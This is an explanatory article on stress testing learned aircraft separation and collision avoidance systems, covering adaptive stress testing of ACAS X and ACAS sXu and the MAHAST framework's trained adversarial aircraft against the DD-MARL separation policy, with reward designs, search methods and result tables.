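# Stress testing AI aircraft separation systems with trained adversarial aircraft

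## Separation assurance and the learned systems that provide it

Separation assurance means keeping every pair of aircraft at least a required minimum distance apart by changing their speed, heading or altitude. Human air traffic controllers do this today. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks to do it in simulation, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Stress testing searches for situations in which such a network fails. Ordinary simulated traffic rarely produces these situations, so some researchers now train a few of the simulated aircraft to act as adversaries and cause failures. Guo, Brittain and Wei built the main example, the Multi-Agent Hybrid Adaptive Stress Testing framework (MAHAST), in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (2023).

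### Losing separation and nearly colliding

The required distance depends on the airspace. For en route flight, the cruising part of a journey, the standard is 5 nautical miles laterally and 1,000 feet vertically, according to Tran, Pham and colleagues in *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*. The distances are shorter near airports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells its controllers, in *Section 5. Radar Separation*, to keep aircraft 3 miles apart when they are within 40 miles of a single radar antenna and 5 miles apart beyond that. In July 2015 the FAA also began allowing 3-mile separation in some en route airspace up to about 23,000 feet, according to AIN's *FAA Expands Use of 3-nm Separation at Mid-Altitudes* (2015).

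A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance. MAHAST and the system it tests both set this minimum at 3 nautical miles, which is lenient for cruising traffic. Two aircraft that pass 4 nautical miles apart count as safe in these simulations but would violate the usual en route standard.

The vocabulary varies between papers, which causes confusion. Guo and colleagues call a loss of separation a "conflict", and in one passage they describe the failure as a collision, although their adversaries earn full reward at 3 miles. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, reserve "conflict" for a prediction that two aircraft will lose separation within a set look-ahead time if neither changes its speed or path. Controllers see many such predicted conflicts in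 an ordinary shift, and nearly all of them end without a loss of separation.

The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* defines a near mid-air collision (NMAC) as an incident in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, or in which a pilot or crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. Aircraft that have just lost separation at three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet, are about 36 times farther apart than that 500-foot threshold. Researchers also adjust the NMAC threshold to suit their aircraft, so counts from different studies can't be compared directly. Aziz and Wei keep the 500 feet. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023) requires less than 500 feet horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. For small drones, *Adversarial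 RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically.

As two aircraft close in on each other, an onboard collision avoidance system takes over as a last resort. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). According to Aziz and Wei, when speed changes have not solved the problem in time, the onboard system issues coordinated vertical commands, such as a climb for one aircraft and a descent for the other. Separation assurance works earlier and at longer range, and if it works well, the collision avoidance system is not needed. A loss of separation therefore removes one layer of protection but leaves another in place. Engineers stress-tested the collision avoidance layer first. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports a search for near mid-air collisions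 (NMACs) in prototypes of ACAS X.

### Teaching one aircraft to keep its distance

In a simple example, an aircraft is flying towards a point where another route crosses its own. Every 12 seconds a program reads a few numbers, such as the aircraft's speed, its distance to the crossing, and the position and speed of the traffic on the other route. These numbers are the observation (many papers say "state"). The program then chooses an action: slow down, hold speed or speed up. The simulator moves all the aircraft forward by 12 seconds and returns a reward, a number that scores the new situation. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward over a flight.

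Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, designed the system that MAHAST later tested. Their reward depends only on d, the distance in nautical miles to the nearest other aircraft:

- −1 if d is below 3
- −0.1 + 0.005 d if d is at least 3 and below 10
- 0 otherwise

The penalty is 0.05 just inside 10 miles, grows slowly to 0.085 at 3 miles, and then jumps to 1. There is no bonus for punctuality or smooth flying. Future penalties are multiplied by 0.99 for each decision before they occur. A loss of separation five minutes (25 decisions) away still weighs about 78% as much as an immediate one, so slowing down early is worthwhile.

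Most of this work trains the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The network's "actor" output gives a probability for each action, and its "critic" output predicts the reward still to come. After a batch of simulated flights, the algorithm calculates the advantage, A, of each action by subtracting the critic's prediction from the reward that followed. The sign of A indicates whether the action should become more probable in that situation (positive) or less probable (negative).

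The danger is in moving too far on the evidence of a few flights, since one large update can ruin a policy that was working. PPO guards against this by maximizing the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is a small number (0.2 in Brittain and Wei's system). Suppose the old policy slowed the aircraft down half the time in some situation, and slowing down went better than the critic predicted. Raising the probability from 50% to 60% improves the objective. Going past 60% adds nothing, so the pressure to change stops there until the next batch of flights.

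### Many aircraft learning at once

The problem gets harder when every aircraft has a learning policy. Each aircraft's environment includes the others, so it keeps changing as they learn. A manoeuvre that worked early in training can stop working once a neighbouring aircraft no longer gives way. Brittain and Wei note that training each aircraft separately often fails for this reason.

They used centralized learning with decentralized execution instead. During training, all the aircraft feed their experience into one network. Each aircraft then flies with its own copy of that network and acts on its own observation, so one may slow down while another speeds up even though their copies are identical. When two aircraft lose separation, only those two receive the −1 penalty. Because the shared network is trained to improve the return of all aircraft together, it can learn cooperative behavior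 that nobody programmed.

Those habits depend on nearby aircraft cooperating. In Brittain and Wei's simulations, every aircraft ran the same policy in both training and the final test, so the network was never exposed to an aircraft that flew by other rules.

### The system under test: DD-MARL

Brittain and Wei called their system the Deep Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning framework (DD-MARL). Guo and colleagues, who cite a conference paper on it from the same year, chose to test it because they judged its performance state of the art, which should make failures harder to find.

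The network receives its own aircraft's distance to the end of the route, speed, acceleration, distance to the intersection and route identifier. It receives the same items for the three closest relevant aircraft, plus the distance to each and the required separation. An aircraft is relevant if it is on the same route, or if it is on a crossing route and has not yet reached the intersection. Brittain and Wei found that training did not converge well without this filter. The network can choose the minimum cruise speed, the current speed or the maximum cruise speed. Aircraft cannot leave their routes, so the network can separate crossing aircraft only by controlling speed.

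The training and testing took place in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. BlueSky runs faster than real time and limits each aircraft to the speeds its type can fly. Most later work on learned separation uses it too. In *AAM-Gym*, Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues (2022) judged its fidelity suitable for large airspace studies and short-term conflict management. They also noted that simulation lets researchers try situations too dangerous to stage with real aircraft. BlueSky's developers did not design it for reinforcement learning, which needs huge numbers of runs, and researchers later wrote an extension that runs many copies in parallel.

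Brittain and Wei simulated two sectors, one with three routes and two intersections, and one where two routes merged. In each episode, 30 Boeing 747-400s entered at random intervals of 4, 5 or 6 minutes, and the episode ended when the last one had left. They trained the network for 20,000 episodes on the intersections, which took less than four days, and for 5,000 on the merging point. They then froze each policy and ran it for 200 more episodes.

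At the intersections, an average of 29.99 out of 30 aircraft got through without losing separation. At the merging point, all 30 did in every episode. These are the 99.97% and 100% success rates that later papers repeat. Brittain and Wei describe them as shares of conflicts resolved, but they counted aircraft. The 200 intersection episodes contained 6,000 aircraft, so a mean of 29.99 implies that two failed. The reported standard deviation, 0.141, is what results if both failures fell in the same episode, so the missing 0.03% appears to be one pair of aircraft that lost separation once.

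That record is impressive, but a single failure is almost no evidence of what makes the system fail. Brittain and Wei suspected that some arrangements of traffic make it impossible to keep all aircraft 3 miles apart. They proposed handing such cases to a human controller but did not analyse the failure itself.

### From three neighbours to transformers

The most obvious limit of the 2019 design was its fixed-size input. The designer has to choose how many neighbouring aircraft to include, and the nearest is not always the most important. A nearby aircraft may clear a crossing long before the controlled aircraft arrives, while a more distant one may reach it at the same time. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) replaced the fixed list with an attention network, which assigns a learned weight to every aircraft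 in the sector and combines their information into a summary of constant length.

They compared it with the closest-neighbours design, now with five neighbours, on three new sectors with 30 aircraft each. With the attention network, an average of 29.99, 30 and 30 aircraft got through without losing separation. With the older design, the averages were 29.88, 29.93 and 28.76, so more than one aircraft per episode lost separation in the third sector, on average. When speeds were chosen at random, the averages fell to 17.77, 10.36 and 17.45, which confirms that the traffic needs managing.

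The 2023 system of Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden applied attention networks to air taxis in low-altitude corridors over New York City. It added climb and descend commands and replaced PPO with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can keep learning from flights made under older versions of the policy.

The newest of these designs, published in January 2026, uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with one token per aircraft instead of one per word. Aziz and Wei built it because learned policies tend to fit the airspace they trained in and may become unsafe in a different layout or in heavier traffic. They varied the crossing angle and traffic density during training, then tested on the training layout and three new ones. Their best version averaged 0.002 NMACs per episode, compared with 0.027 for a model built on attention alone. It also spent about 40% less time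 in loss of separation overall, here with a 5-mile threshold, but slightly more than the attention model in the least structured layout. Aziz and Wei suspect that speed changes alone are not effective enough there.

MAHAST tested only the 2019 design, so its findings cannot be applied to the successors without new tests. The successors' higher average performance does not show that they would withstand an adversary.

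### Why random traffic finds so little

All of these evaluations simulate a few hundred or a few thousand episodes of randomly generated traffic and report the average. This measures how well a system handles the traffic it usually meets, but it is a poor way to detect rare failures. A system that failed once in several thousand episodes would very probably show a perfect score over 200. The DD-MARL test traffic also came from the same generator as the training traffic, with the same routes, arrival intervals and cooperative neighbours, so it could hardly expose a weakness outside those conditions.

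Running more random simulations helps only slowly, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the combination of rare failures and a vast space of possible scenarios. For example, an aircraft that chooses among three speeds every 12 seconds makes 50 choices in ten minutes. That allows 3⁵⁰ different sequences, or about 7 × 10²³, even before anyone varies the arrival times or adds a second aircraft. Random sampling spends most of its computing time on uneventful flights, which provide no information about where to search next.

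Formal verification can prove mathematically that a model contains no violations, which testing can never do. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing*, these methods struggle with large and complex state spaces because they must cover them completely, and when a theorem prover fails to find a proof, it remains uncertain whether the property holds. They also need a precise mathematical model of the system, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the limits on model size rule them out for separation systems of this kind.

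DD-MARL is small by current standards, but proving how it will behave is already difficult. Its hidden layers have 32, 256 and 256 units, 544 in all. Each unit either passes a signal on or outputs zero, depending on the input. A proof must account for every on-off pattern that can arise, and 544 units allow up to 2⁵⁴⁴ patterns for one decision by one aircraft. Each decision also changes what the neighbours' copies of the network receive 12 seconds later, so a proof about a busy sector has to follow many copies through many rounds of decisions, along with the aircraft's motion between rounds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives this interaction with many other actors as the reason autonomous systems in general are hard to validate.

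Directed search is a compromise between sampling and proof. The tester treats the separation system as a black box, watches how its aircraft behave, and uses the outcome of each simulation to choose the next one, so a near miss can guide the search towards a failure. This works on a network of any size. However, a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, because the searcher may have been too weak.

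## How one adversary searches for a likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses a reinforcement learning program to search for failures, rewarding it when the system under test fails. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) and tried it on a prototype of ACAS X. The adversary in this early work is a single program rather than an aircraft. It controls whatever the simulation would otherwise leave to chance, such as when a pilot turns or how hard the wind blows.

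### From disturbances to a failure

The tester starts with a simulator that contains the system under test and its surroundings. The tester then lists the disturbances, meaning everything the adversary may vary, and uses expert judgement or recorded data to model how probable each one is. Finally, the tester defines the failure set F, which contains every situation that counts as a failure. For collision avoidance, these are all situations in which two aircraft are within the NMAC distance of each other.

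A simulated run repeats three steps:

1. The adversary picks a disturbance xₜ in the current state sₜ, for example a left turn by one of the pilots.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance, the system under test responds, and all the aircraft move to their next positions.
3. The simulator returns the probability of the disturbance, whether the new state is in F, and usually a distance to failure.

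The run ends at the first failure or at a time limit. The method treats the system under test as a black box, so the same steps work on a neural network, a lookup table or hand-written code.

An adversary with no restrictions can nearly always cause a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so engineers learn little from it. For this reason AST looks for the most probable path to failure. If x₀, x₁ and so on are the disturbances along a path of T steps, and s_T is the state in which it ends, the goal is to

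maximize Σ log p(xₜ) over t = 0, …, T − 1, subject to s_T ∈ F

If the disturbances are the only source of chance in the simulation, the probability of a whole path is the product of their probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which suits reinforcement learning because it adds rewards. The path with the largest sum is also the most probable.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* gives two reasons to look for the most probable failure path. The path may reveal a weakness that engineers can fix, and its probability is an upper bound on that of any other single failure path. The total probability of failure may be much higher than this bound, because thousands of less probable paths can add up. The bound also holds only if the search has found the most probable path, and AST can get stuck on a failure that is only more probable than similar ones.

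### Scoring a path

A learning program cannot use the phrase "subject to" directly, so AST turns the requirement into part of the reward. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, use a reward with three parts at each step:

log p(xₜ) + w · ( d(sₜ) − d(sₜ₊₁) ) + B, where B applies only on reaching failure

The first part penalizes improbable disturbances. The second rewards the adversary when the aircraft move closer to failure and penalizes it when they move away, where d is the distance to failure and w is a fixed weight. B is a large bonus.

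Suppose two aircraft start 3,000 feet outside the NMAC distance, and one pilot makes five decisions. Each time, the pilot holds course with probability 0.9, turns gently towards the other aircraft with probability 0.099, or turns sharply towards it with probability 0.001. The adversary earns one point for every 1,000 feet of progress and 100 points for a failure. Three of the possible paths score as follows:

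| Path | Outcome | Probability | Sum of logs | Progress | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gentle turns, then straight on | NMAC | 0.0071 | −4.94 | 3 | 100 | 98.06 |
| Straight on, then one sharp turn | NMAC | 0.00066 | −7.33 | 3 | 100 | 95.67 |
| Straight on throughout | Miss by 1,000 feet | 0.59 | −0.53 | 2 | 0 | 1.47 |

The first two paths both end in failure, but the gentle drift is about 11 times as probable as the sharp turn, so it scores higher. The third path is by far the most probable but scores lowest because it earns no bonus. If the bonus were 2 points instead of 100, the gentle drift would total only 0.06, and the adversary would learn to prefer an uneventful flight.

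The progress points cannot change the ranking of the two failures. Over a run, they add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever happens in between. Both failures start at a distance of 3,000 feet and end at zero, so both collect 3 points. The progress points only help the adversary find a failure.

The original AST reward, from Lee and colleagues, did not include this help. Each step earned its log-probability, a failure earned zero, and a run that ended without a failure scored minus infinity. A miss by 600 feet was then as bad as a miss by ten miles, so the adversary did little more than sample at random until it happened to hit a failure. Lee and colleagues replaced the infinite penalty with one that grows with the miss distance, the gap between the aircraft at their closest point, and used this version for all their ACAS X tests. The new penalty gives feedback only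 at the end of the run, whereas the progress term gives it at every step.

### Searching by random seed

The FAA supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program. The program keeps an internal memory from one moment to the next, but testers cannot read or set this memory. This makes it hard for a search to return to a promising moment in an earlier run and try a different continuation.

Lee and colleagues got around this problem by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A computer produces "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. In this version of AST, instead of choosing a turn or a climb at each step, the adversary chooses a seed, which the simulator uses to draw a disturbance from the probability model. To return to a moment 20 steps into a run, the adversary resets the simulator and replays the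 first 20 seeds, so it can use the list of seeds in place of the hidden state.

This method only requires a simulator that can reset, advance by one step, report whether the run is over and let the tester set its seed. The tester doesn't have to collect and restore the simulator's memory by hand. *Adaptive Stress Testing* points out that this would be awkward because large simulators often consist of many modules with their own memories. However, seeds have no meaningful order. Seed 41 may produce a gentle climb and seed 42 a steep dive, so success with one seed doesn't indicate whether the next will succeed.

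Monte Carlo tree search copes with this because it treats every seed as a separate branch. The method was already well known from computer Go. The tree begins at the start of the encounter, and each branch leads to the state that follows from one seed. In every run, the algorithm moves down the tree by choosing the seed x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c · √( log N(s) / N(s, x) )

Here Q(s, x) is the average total reward after choosing seed x at point s, N(s) is the number of times the algorithm has visited s, and N(s, x) is the number of times it has tried x there. The first term favours seeds that have worked well. The second adds a bonus that shrinks as a seed is tried more often. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms and was 100 in the ACAS X tests.

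There are far too many seeds to try them all, and an algorithm that always tried a new one would never learn which of the earlier ones were good. The search therefore adds a seed at a point only while the number already there is below k · N(s)^α, where N(s) is the number of visits to that point. With Lee and colleagues' values of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.

When a run reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds it and completes the run with random seeds. It then updates the averages for the seeds that led to the new point. The best path often includes some of these random steps, which the tree does not store, so the later version of the algorithm in *Adaptive Stress Testing* stores the best complete path separately.

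### Testing ACAS X

ACAS X gets its advice in flight from a large lookup table, not a neural network. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance by writing a probabilistic model of how encounters develop and applying dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from later outcomes to earlier decisions. The ACAS X tests therefore show that AST can find failures in complicated software, but they are not evidence about how learned separation systems fail.

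Random simulation had already shown that ACAS X was very safe on average. Lee and colleagues report that in 1.5 million simulated encounters, the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with ACAS X was 0.28% of the risk without any collision avoidance system, compared with 0.8% for TCAS. They counted an NMAC when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They wanted to know what the remaining NMACs looked like.

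Every aircraft in the simulation carried its own copy of ACAS X and had noise-free sensors. For the two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues took starting positions and pilot behavior from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data covering US airspace. For the three-aircraft encounters, they spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle and pointed them at the center, which the aircraft would reach after about 40 seconds without intervention.

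The adversary chose what the pilots would do without an advisory from ACAS X, including their turns, climbs and changes of speed. When ACAS X issued an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", the pilots obeyed it perfectly, but only after five seconds for the first advisory and three seconds for any later one. During the first delay they kept doing what the adversary had chosen. The adversary could still turn an aircraft while its pilot was obeying, because the advisories concern only vertical movement.

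The search found an NMAC in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs each. These figures are not failure rates for ACAS X in service, because the starting positions were already likely to lead to a close approach and the adversary then looked for the worst continuation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that a later prototype had an NMAC in about one of every 5,700 encounters in a random simulation of nearly six million. The search may have missed failures in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters.

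*Adaptive Stress Testing* also compares tree search with random sampling on the same laptop, giving each the same computing time instead of the same number of runs. This is fairer because tree search spends extra time choosing its seeds. Tree search found more NMACs as the time limit increased, while random sampling found none in the 100 encounters at any time limit. The gap is convincing, but plain random sampling is a weak baseline, and the comparison leaves out importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards.

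### What went wrong in the encounters

Timing caused many of the two-aircraft failures. In one encounter, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to one aircraft, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The aircraft was then below the other one, so climbing brought them closer together. ACAS X later reversed the advisory, but the pilot's delay in responding again left too little time to avoid a near mid-air collision, which occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

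Fast turns made the timing worse. In another case, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended quickly, so they met almost head-on. In other cases, the adversary had the pilot accelerate opposite to the advisory during the delay before obeying it. ACAS X still resolved most of these encounters, and defeating it usually took a very aggressive manoeuvre.

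The adversary also found a near equivalent of the swerving car. Two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes, and just before they passed, one accelerated vertically towards the other. This would be even rarer in real life than in the simulation, because ACAS X issues traffic alerts well before its first advisory, so the pilots would know about each other. The simulation left these alerts out. Designers could make the system intervene earlier against such manoeuvres, but it would then give more unnecessary warnings in ordinary traffic.

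This case shows how much AST depends on its probability model. The likelihood term is supposed to keep the adversary away from freak behavior, but it works only if the model assigns that behavior a low probability. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* lists accurate models of everyone in the scenario as a requirement of the method.

Few of the failures had a single cause. In the altitude-crossing case, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, which shortened the time available, and one of them had made two vertical manoeuvres before its first advisory. Lee and colleagues worked through the causes by sorting the failures into groups by hand.

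With three aircraft, the search found a weakness in how the copies of ACAS X coordinate. The copies exchange messages in pairs to agree on which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two others normally stays level and lets them pass above and below. In the failures, all three received contradictory messages at once, and the system gave them all the same vertical speed to follow. The pilots obeyed, so the aircraft gained no vertical separation and converged until an NMAC occurred after 38 seconds.

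The ACAS X developers already knew about this deadlock, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it. Because AST rediscovered a known fault, the result is good evidence that it can find real faults without being told where to look, but weaker evidence that it finds faults experts would miss. In a different three-aircraft case, one aircraft was caught between another below it and a third descending from above, which Lee and colleagues admitted was a somewhat unfair test.

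They gave the ACAS X team their findings, which became part of the case for certifying the system. The US aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. By then, *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, had extended the method to look for encounters in which one of the two systems fails and the other does not.

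### What the likelihood figures mean

Lee and colleagues published a probability density for each example and described it as a relative measure of how likely the path was. The density is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude-crossing failure and 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the three-aircraft deadlock. The second density is about a hundred billion times higher, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the deadlock is that much more likely.

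Lipkis and Agogino reject this reading, arguing that such densities are not meaningful in absolute or relative terms and that people can easily mistake them for proof of an exceptionally low risk. A density describes one exact path, including every turn and climb, but safety depends on the combined probability of all the similar paths that end the same way. A failure with a low density may therefore be more likely than one with a high density, if the first has a huge number of close variants and the second disappears when a pilot turns half a degree less.

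The figures also depend on the units. If the model expresses a climb rate in feet per minute instead of feet per second, its density falls by a factor of 60, and a path contains dozens of such numbers. Lipkis and Agogino are right that these values cannot serve as risk estimates. They are still useful inside the search, where the adversary compares paths from the same starting position under the same model, because there they only have to favour ordinary manoeuvres over bizarre ones.

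### From a list of seeds to a trained policy

Tree search also tends to return many small variations of the same failure. Its result applies to only one starting position, so the tester must start a new search from scratch for every encounter. Lipkis and Agogino describe this as a large waste of computation.

The alternative is to train a failure policy, a neural network that takes the current state and returns a disturbance likely to lead to failure. It trains on many starting positions, and it can also act in new situations because neural networks can interpolate between the ones they were trained on. This requires more access than the seed method, because the adversary has to observe the aircraft's positions and speeds and set the disturbances directly, but it doesn't need access to the internals of the system under test.

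In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* (2022), Lipkis, Lee and colleagues applied this approach to ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. They trained the adversary with PPO, the algorithm Brittain and Wei used to teach aircraft to keep their distance, and report that it performed significantly better than tree search. They repeated the search with different settings for how the drones fly and coordinate, then grouped the failures into broad categories with example encounters for each. They wanted to avoid relying on experts to set up encounters likely to produce failures, because a search that starts from expected problems may miss unexpected ones.

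A failure here is a small near mid-air collision, in which two drones come within 50 feet of each other horizontally and 15 feet vertically. The danger zone around a drone has less than 1/600 the volume of the one in the ACAS X tests, so the adversary has a much smaller target.

In a case study that Lipkis and Agogino presented in slides in May 2023, the adversary chose each drone's turning rate, vertical rate and forward acceleration, with total acceleration limited to half that of gravity. The drones began to follow ACAS sXu's advice after one second. The trained adversary achieved a "failure elicitation rate" of 97%, which presumably means that 97% of the runs it controlled ended in a small near mid-air collision.

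The 97% figure is far above the 18% from the first ACAS X tests, but most of the conditions had also changed, including the aircraft, the software under test, the failure threshold and the pilots' delay, so we cannot tell how much of the increase is due to PPO. Like the earlier figure, 97% measures the adversary's strength, not the risk to drones in ordinary traffic. Lipkis and Agogino do not state how many encounters they ran or how probable the manoeuvres that caused failures were. The probabilities matter because a policy that causes failures through rare behaviour would be less worrying than one that needs only ordinary flying.

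The one encounter illustrated in the slides cannot serve as an example of the failures behind the 97%, because it does not meet the slides' own definition of a small near mid-air collision. It is titled "freeze failure" and shows ACAS sXu telling one drone not to climb and the other not to descend. According to the labels, the drones missed each other by 2.45 feet vertically, well within the 15-foot limit, but by 182.9 feet horizontally, more than three times the 50-foot limit. The encounter may come from a test with a wider threshold, or the title may refer to undesirable advice that did not quite lead to a near mid-air collision.

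MAHAST also trains its adversaries with PPO. Guo and colleagues present it as an advance on earlier AST work, which they describe as having only one adversary and one tested system. That description does not quite fit the ACAS X tests, in which every aircraft carried its own copy of the system. MAHAST differs more from earlier work in its reward. Its adversaries earn reward for getting close to other aircraft, and the reward has no log-likelihood term, so it does not penalise improbable sequences of manoeuvres.

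## How several adversarial aircraft are trained together

MAHAST contains three search programs, called solvers. The dynamic solver trains adversarial aircraft, the static solver varies the traffic conditions, and the hybrid solver does both. In the dynamic solver's first tests, every aircraft receives full information. Up to five adversaries fly among 30 aircraft, and copies of DD-MARL, the system being tested, control the others.

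### The sector and the controls

The test sector has two routes that cross at one intersection. In each episode, 30 Airbus A320s enter at intervals of 4, 5 or 6 minutes. Aircraft cannot leave their routes, so they control only their speed, within a range of 156 to 346 knots of calibrated airspeed (roughly, what the pilot's instrument shows). Every 12 seconds, each aircraft, whether adversarial or tested, chooses to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Guo and colleagues give 12 seconds as the worst-case interval between radar updates in en route airspace.

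Within these limits, an adversary can cause trouble only by slowing down in front of a follower, catching up with the aircraft ahead, or timing its arrival at the crossing to coincide with an aircraft on the other route. A fast aircraft directly behind a slow one can close the gap at up to 190 knots, or about 0.6 nautical miles per decision. At that rate, the gap shrinks from 10 miles to 3 in a little over two minutes, ignoring wind, altitude and the time needed to accelerate.

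Before each decision, each adversary observes itself and the five closest aircraft. The observation follows DD-MARL's format, although the version Brittain and Wei described included only three neighbours. The observation doesn't identify which neighbours are adversaries, so an adversary can only guess from how they are flying at that moment.

The tested aircraft also receive the state of every other aircraft, including the adversaries. Guo and colleagues accept that this makes failures harder to find. It also makes them more informative, because missing state information cannot be the cause.

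An adversary's flight ends when it loses separation with any aircraft or reaches the sector exit, so each adversary can normally be involved in only one failure per episode.

### The reward for getting close

At each decision, the adversary's reward depends on d, the distance in nautical miles to its closest aircraft:

- 1 if d is below 3
- α + δd if d is at least 3 and below 10
- 0 otherwise

Guo and colleagues state only that α and δ keep the reward between 0 and 1, and do not publish their values. DD-MARL's own reward changes at the same two distances but consists of penalties, so reversing its signs gives plausible illustrative values of α = 0.1 and δ = −0.005. With these values, an adversary earns 0.1 − 0.005 × 8 = 0.06 at 8 miles and 0.075 at 5 miles. The reward reaches 0.085 at 3 miles and jumps to 1 below that. With α = 1 and δ = −0.1, the reward would rise more steeply, from 0.2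 at 8 miles to 0.5 at 5 miles.

The steepness matters because the adversary collects this reward at every decision. It can earn points in MAHAST by loitering near another aircraft, whereas loitering earns nothing in Lipkis and Agogino's reward for a single adversary, where the points for progress depend only on the starting and final distances. With the gentler constants, following another aircraft just outside 3 miles for 12 decisions, or 2.4 minutes, earns about as much as a loss of separation. With the steeper constants, two decisions are enough. The best strategy may therefore be to shadow an aircraft and close in later, or never. Guo and colleagues show no example flights, so it is unclear whether their adversaries learned to do this.

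Unlike the reward in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the MAHAST reward has no likelihood term, so an adversary is not penalised for swinging between its lowest and highest speeds for a whole flight. Only the fixed routes and the speed limits restrict how unrealistic its manoeuvres can be.

The formula also treats all neighbours the same, whether they are adversaries or tested aircraft. Two adversaries that lose separation with each other both earn the full reward, although their failure is not evidence about DD-MARL. When two tested aircraft lose separation with each other, no adversary earns a reward for it.

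### One network, many copies

Formally, MAHAST has n adversaries and m tested aircraft. Adversary i receives an observation sᵢ, chooses an action aᵢ and earns a reward rᵢ. Its next observation depends on the actions of all n adversaries as well as its own. Each adversary's goal is to

maximize E[ Σ rᵢ(t) ]

where the sum covers all the decisions t in its flight and E is the average over possible episodes. The tested aircraft are not learners in this problem. Their policy is already trained, so the adversaries experience them as part of the environment.

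Guo and colleagues train one network for all the adversaries, although this notation allows each to have its own policy. As in DD-MARL, learning is centralized and execution is decentralized. PPO updates the network from all the adversaries' pooled experience, and each adversary flies with its own copy.

Pooling gives the network more experience per episode, since five adversaries produce five flights to learn from instead of one. It also lets a tester add another adversary by giving it a copy of the trained network, with no further training. Guo and colleagues present this as an advantage, but they do not state whether they trained separate networks for one, two and five adversaries or reused the same network.

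Roles are also assigned at random in every training episode. Earlier stress tests generally fixed the roles, for example by always testing the leading aircraft. An adversary trained that way can learn to catch up from behind but be useless when it flies in front. With random roles, the network has to learn to act from any position in the queue on either route.

Assigning roles at random measures the harm an adversary can do from an average position. Some positions are probably much more dangerous, such as one shortly before the crossing with traffic close behind. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a search for such positions. An upper level chooses which agents to turn into adversaries, and a lower level trains them against victims with a fixed policy. This suits a worst-case test better than random assignment, but it requires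 searching for the most dangerous agents as well as training them.

### What the adversaries achieved

Guo and colleagues tested one, two and five trained adversaries among the 30 aircraft, with 200 episodes for each number. They compared these with random adversaries, which choose among the three speed actions with equal probability. They measured the failed-aircraft count, which is the average number of aircraft per episode that lose separation. The table breaks this count down by the type of pair involved.

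| Adversaries | Policy | Two adversaries | Adversary and tested aircraft | Two tested aircraft | Total | Adversaries that reached a tested aircraft (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained | 0.00 | 1.84 | 0.18 | 2.02 | 92% |
| 1 | Random | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.17 | 1.20 | 52% |
| 2 | Trained | 0.03 | 3.52 | 0.34 | 3.89 | 88% |
| 2 | Random | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.21 | 2.12 | 47% |
| 5 | Trained | 0.16 | 4.97 | 0.17 | 5.30 | 50% |
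| 5 | Random | 0.40 | 4.53 | 0.27 | 5.20 | 45% |

The last column is an inference, not a published result. It assumes that the metric counts both aircraft in a pair, so each loss of separation adds 2. For a single trained adversary, a count of 1.84 then means 0.92 losses of separation per episode. Since the adversary's flight ends at its first loss of separation, it succeeded in about 92% of episodes. If the metric counted only one aircraft per pair, the adversary would have to cause 1.84 losses of separation per episode, which is practically impossible when its flight ends at the first.

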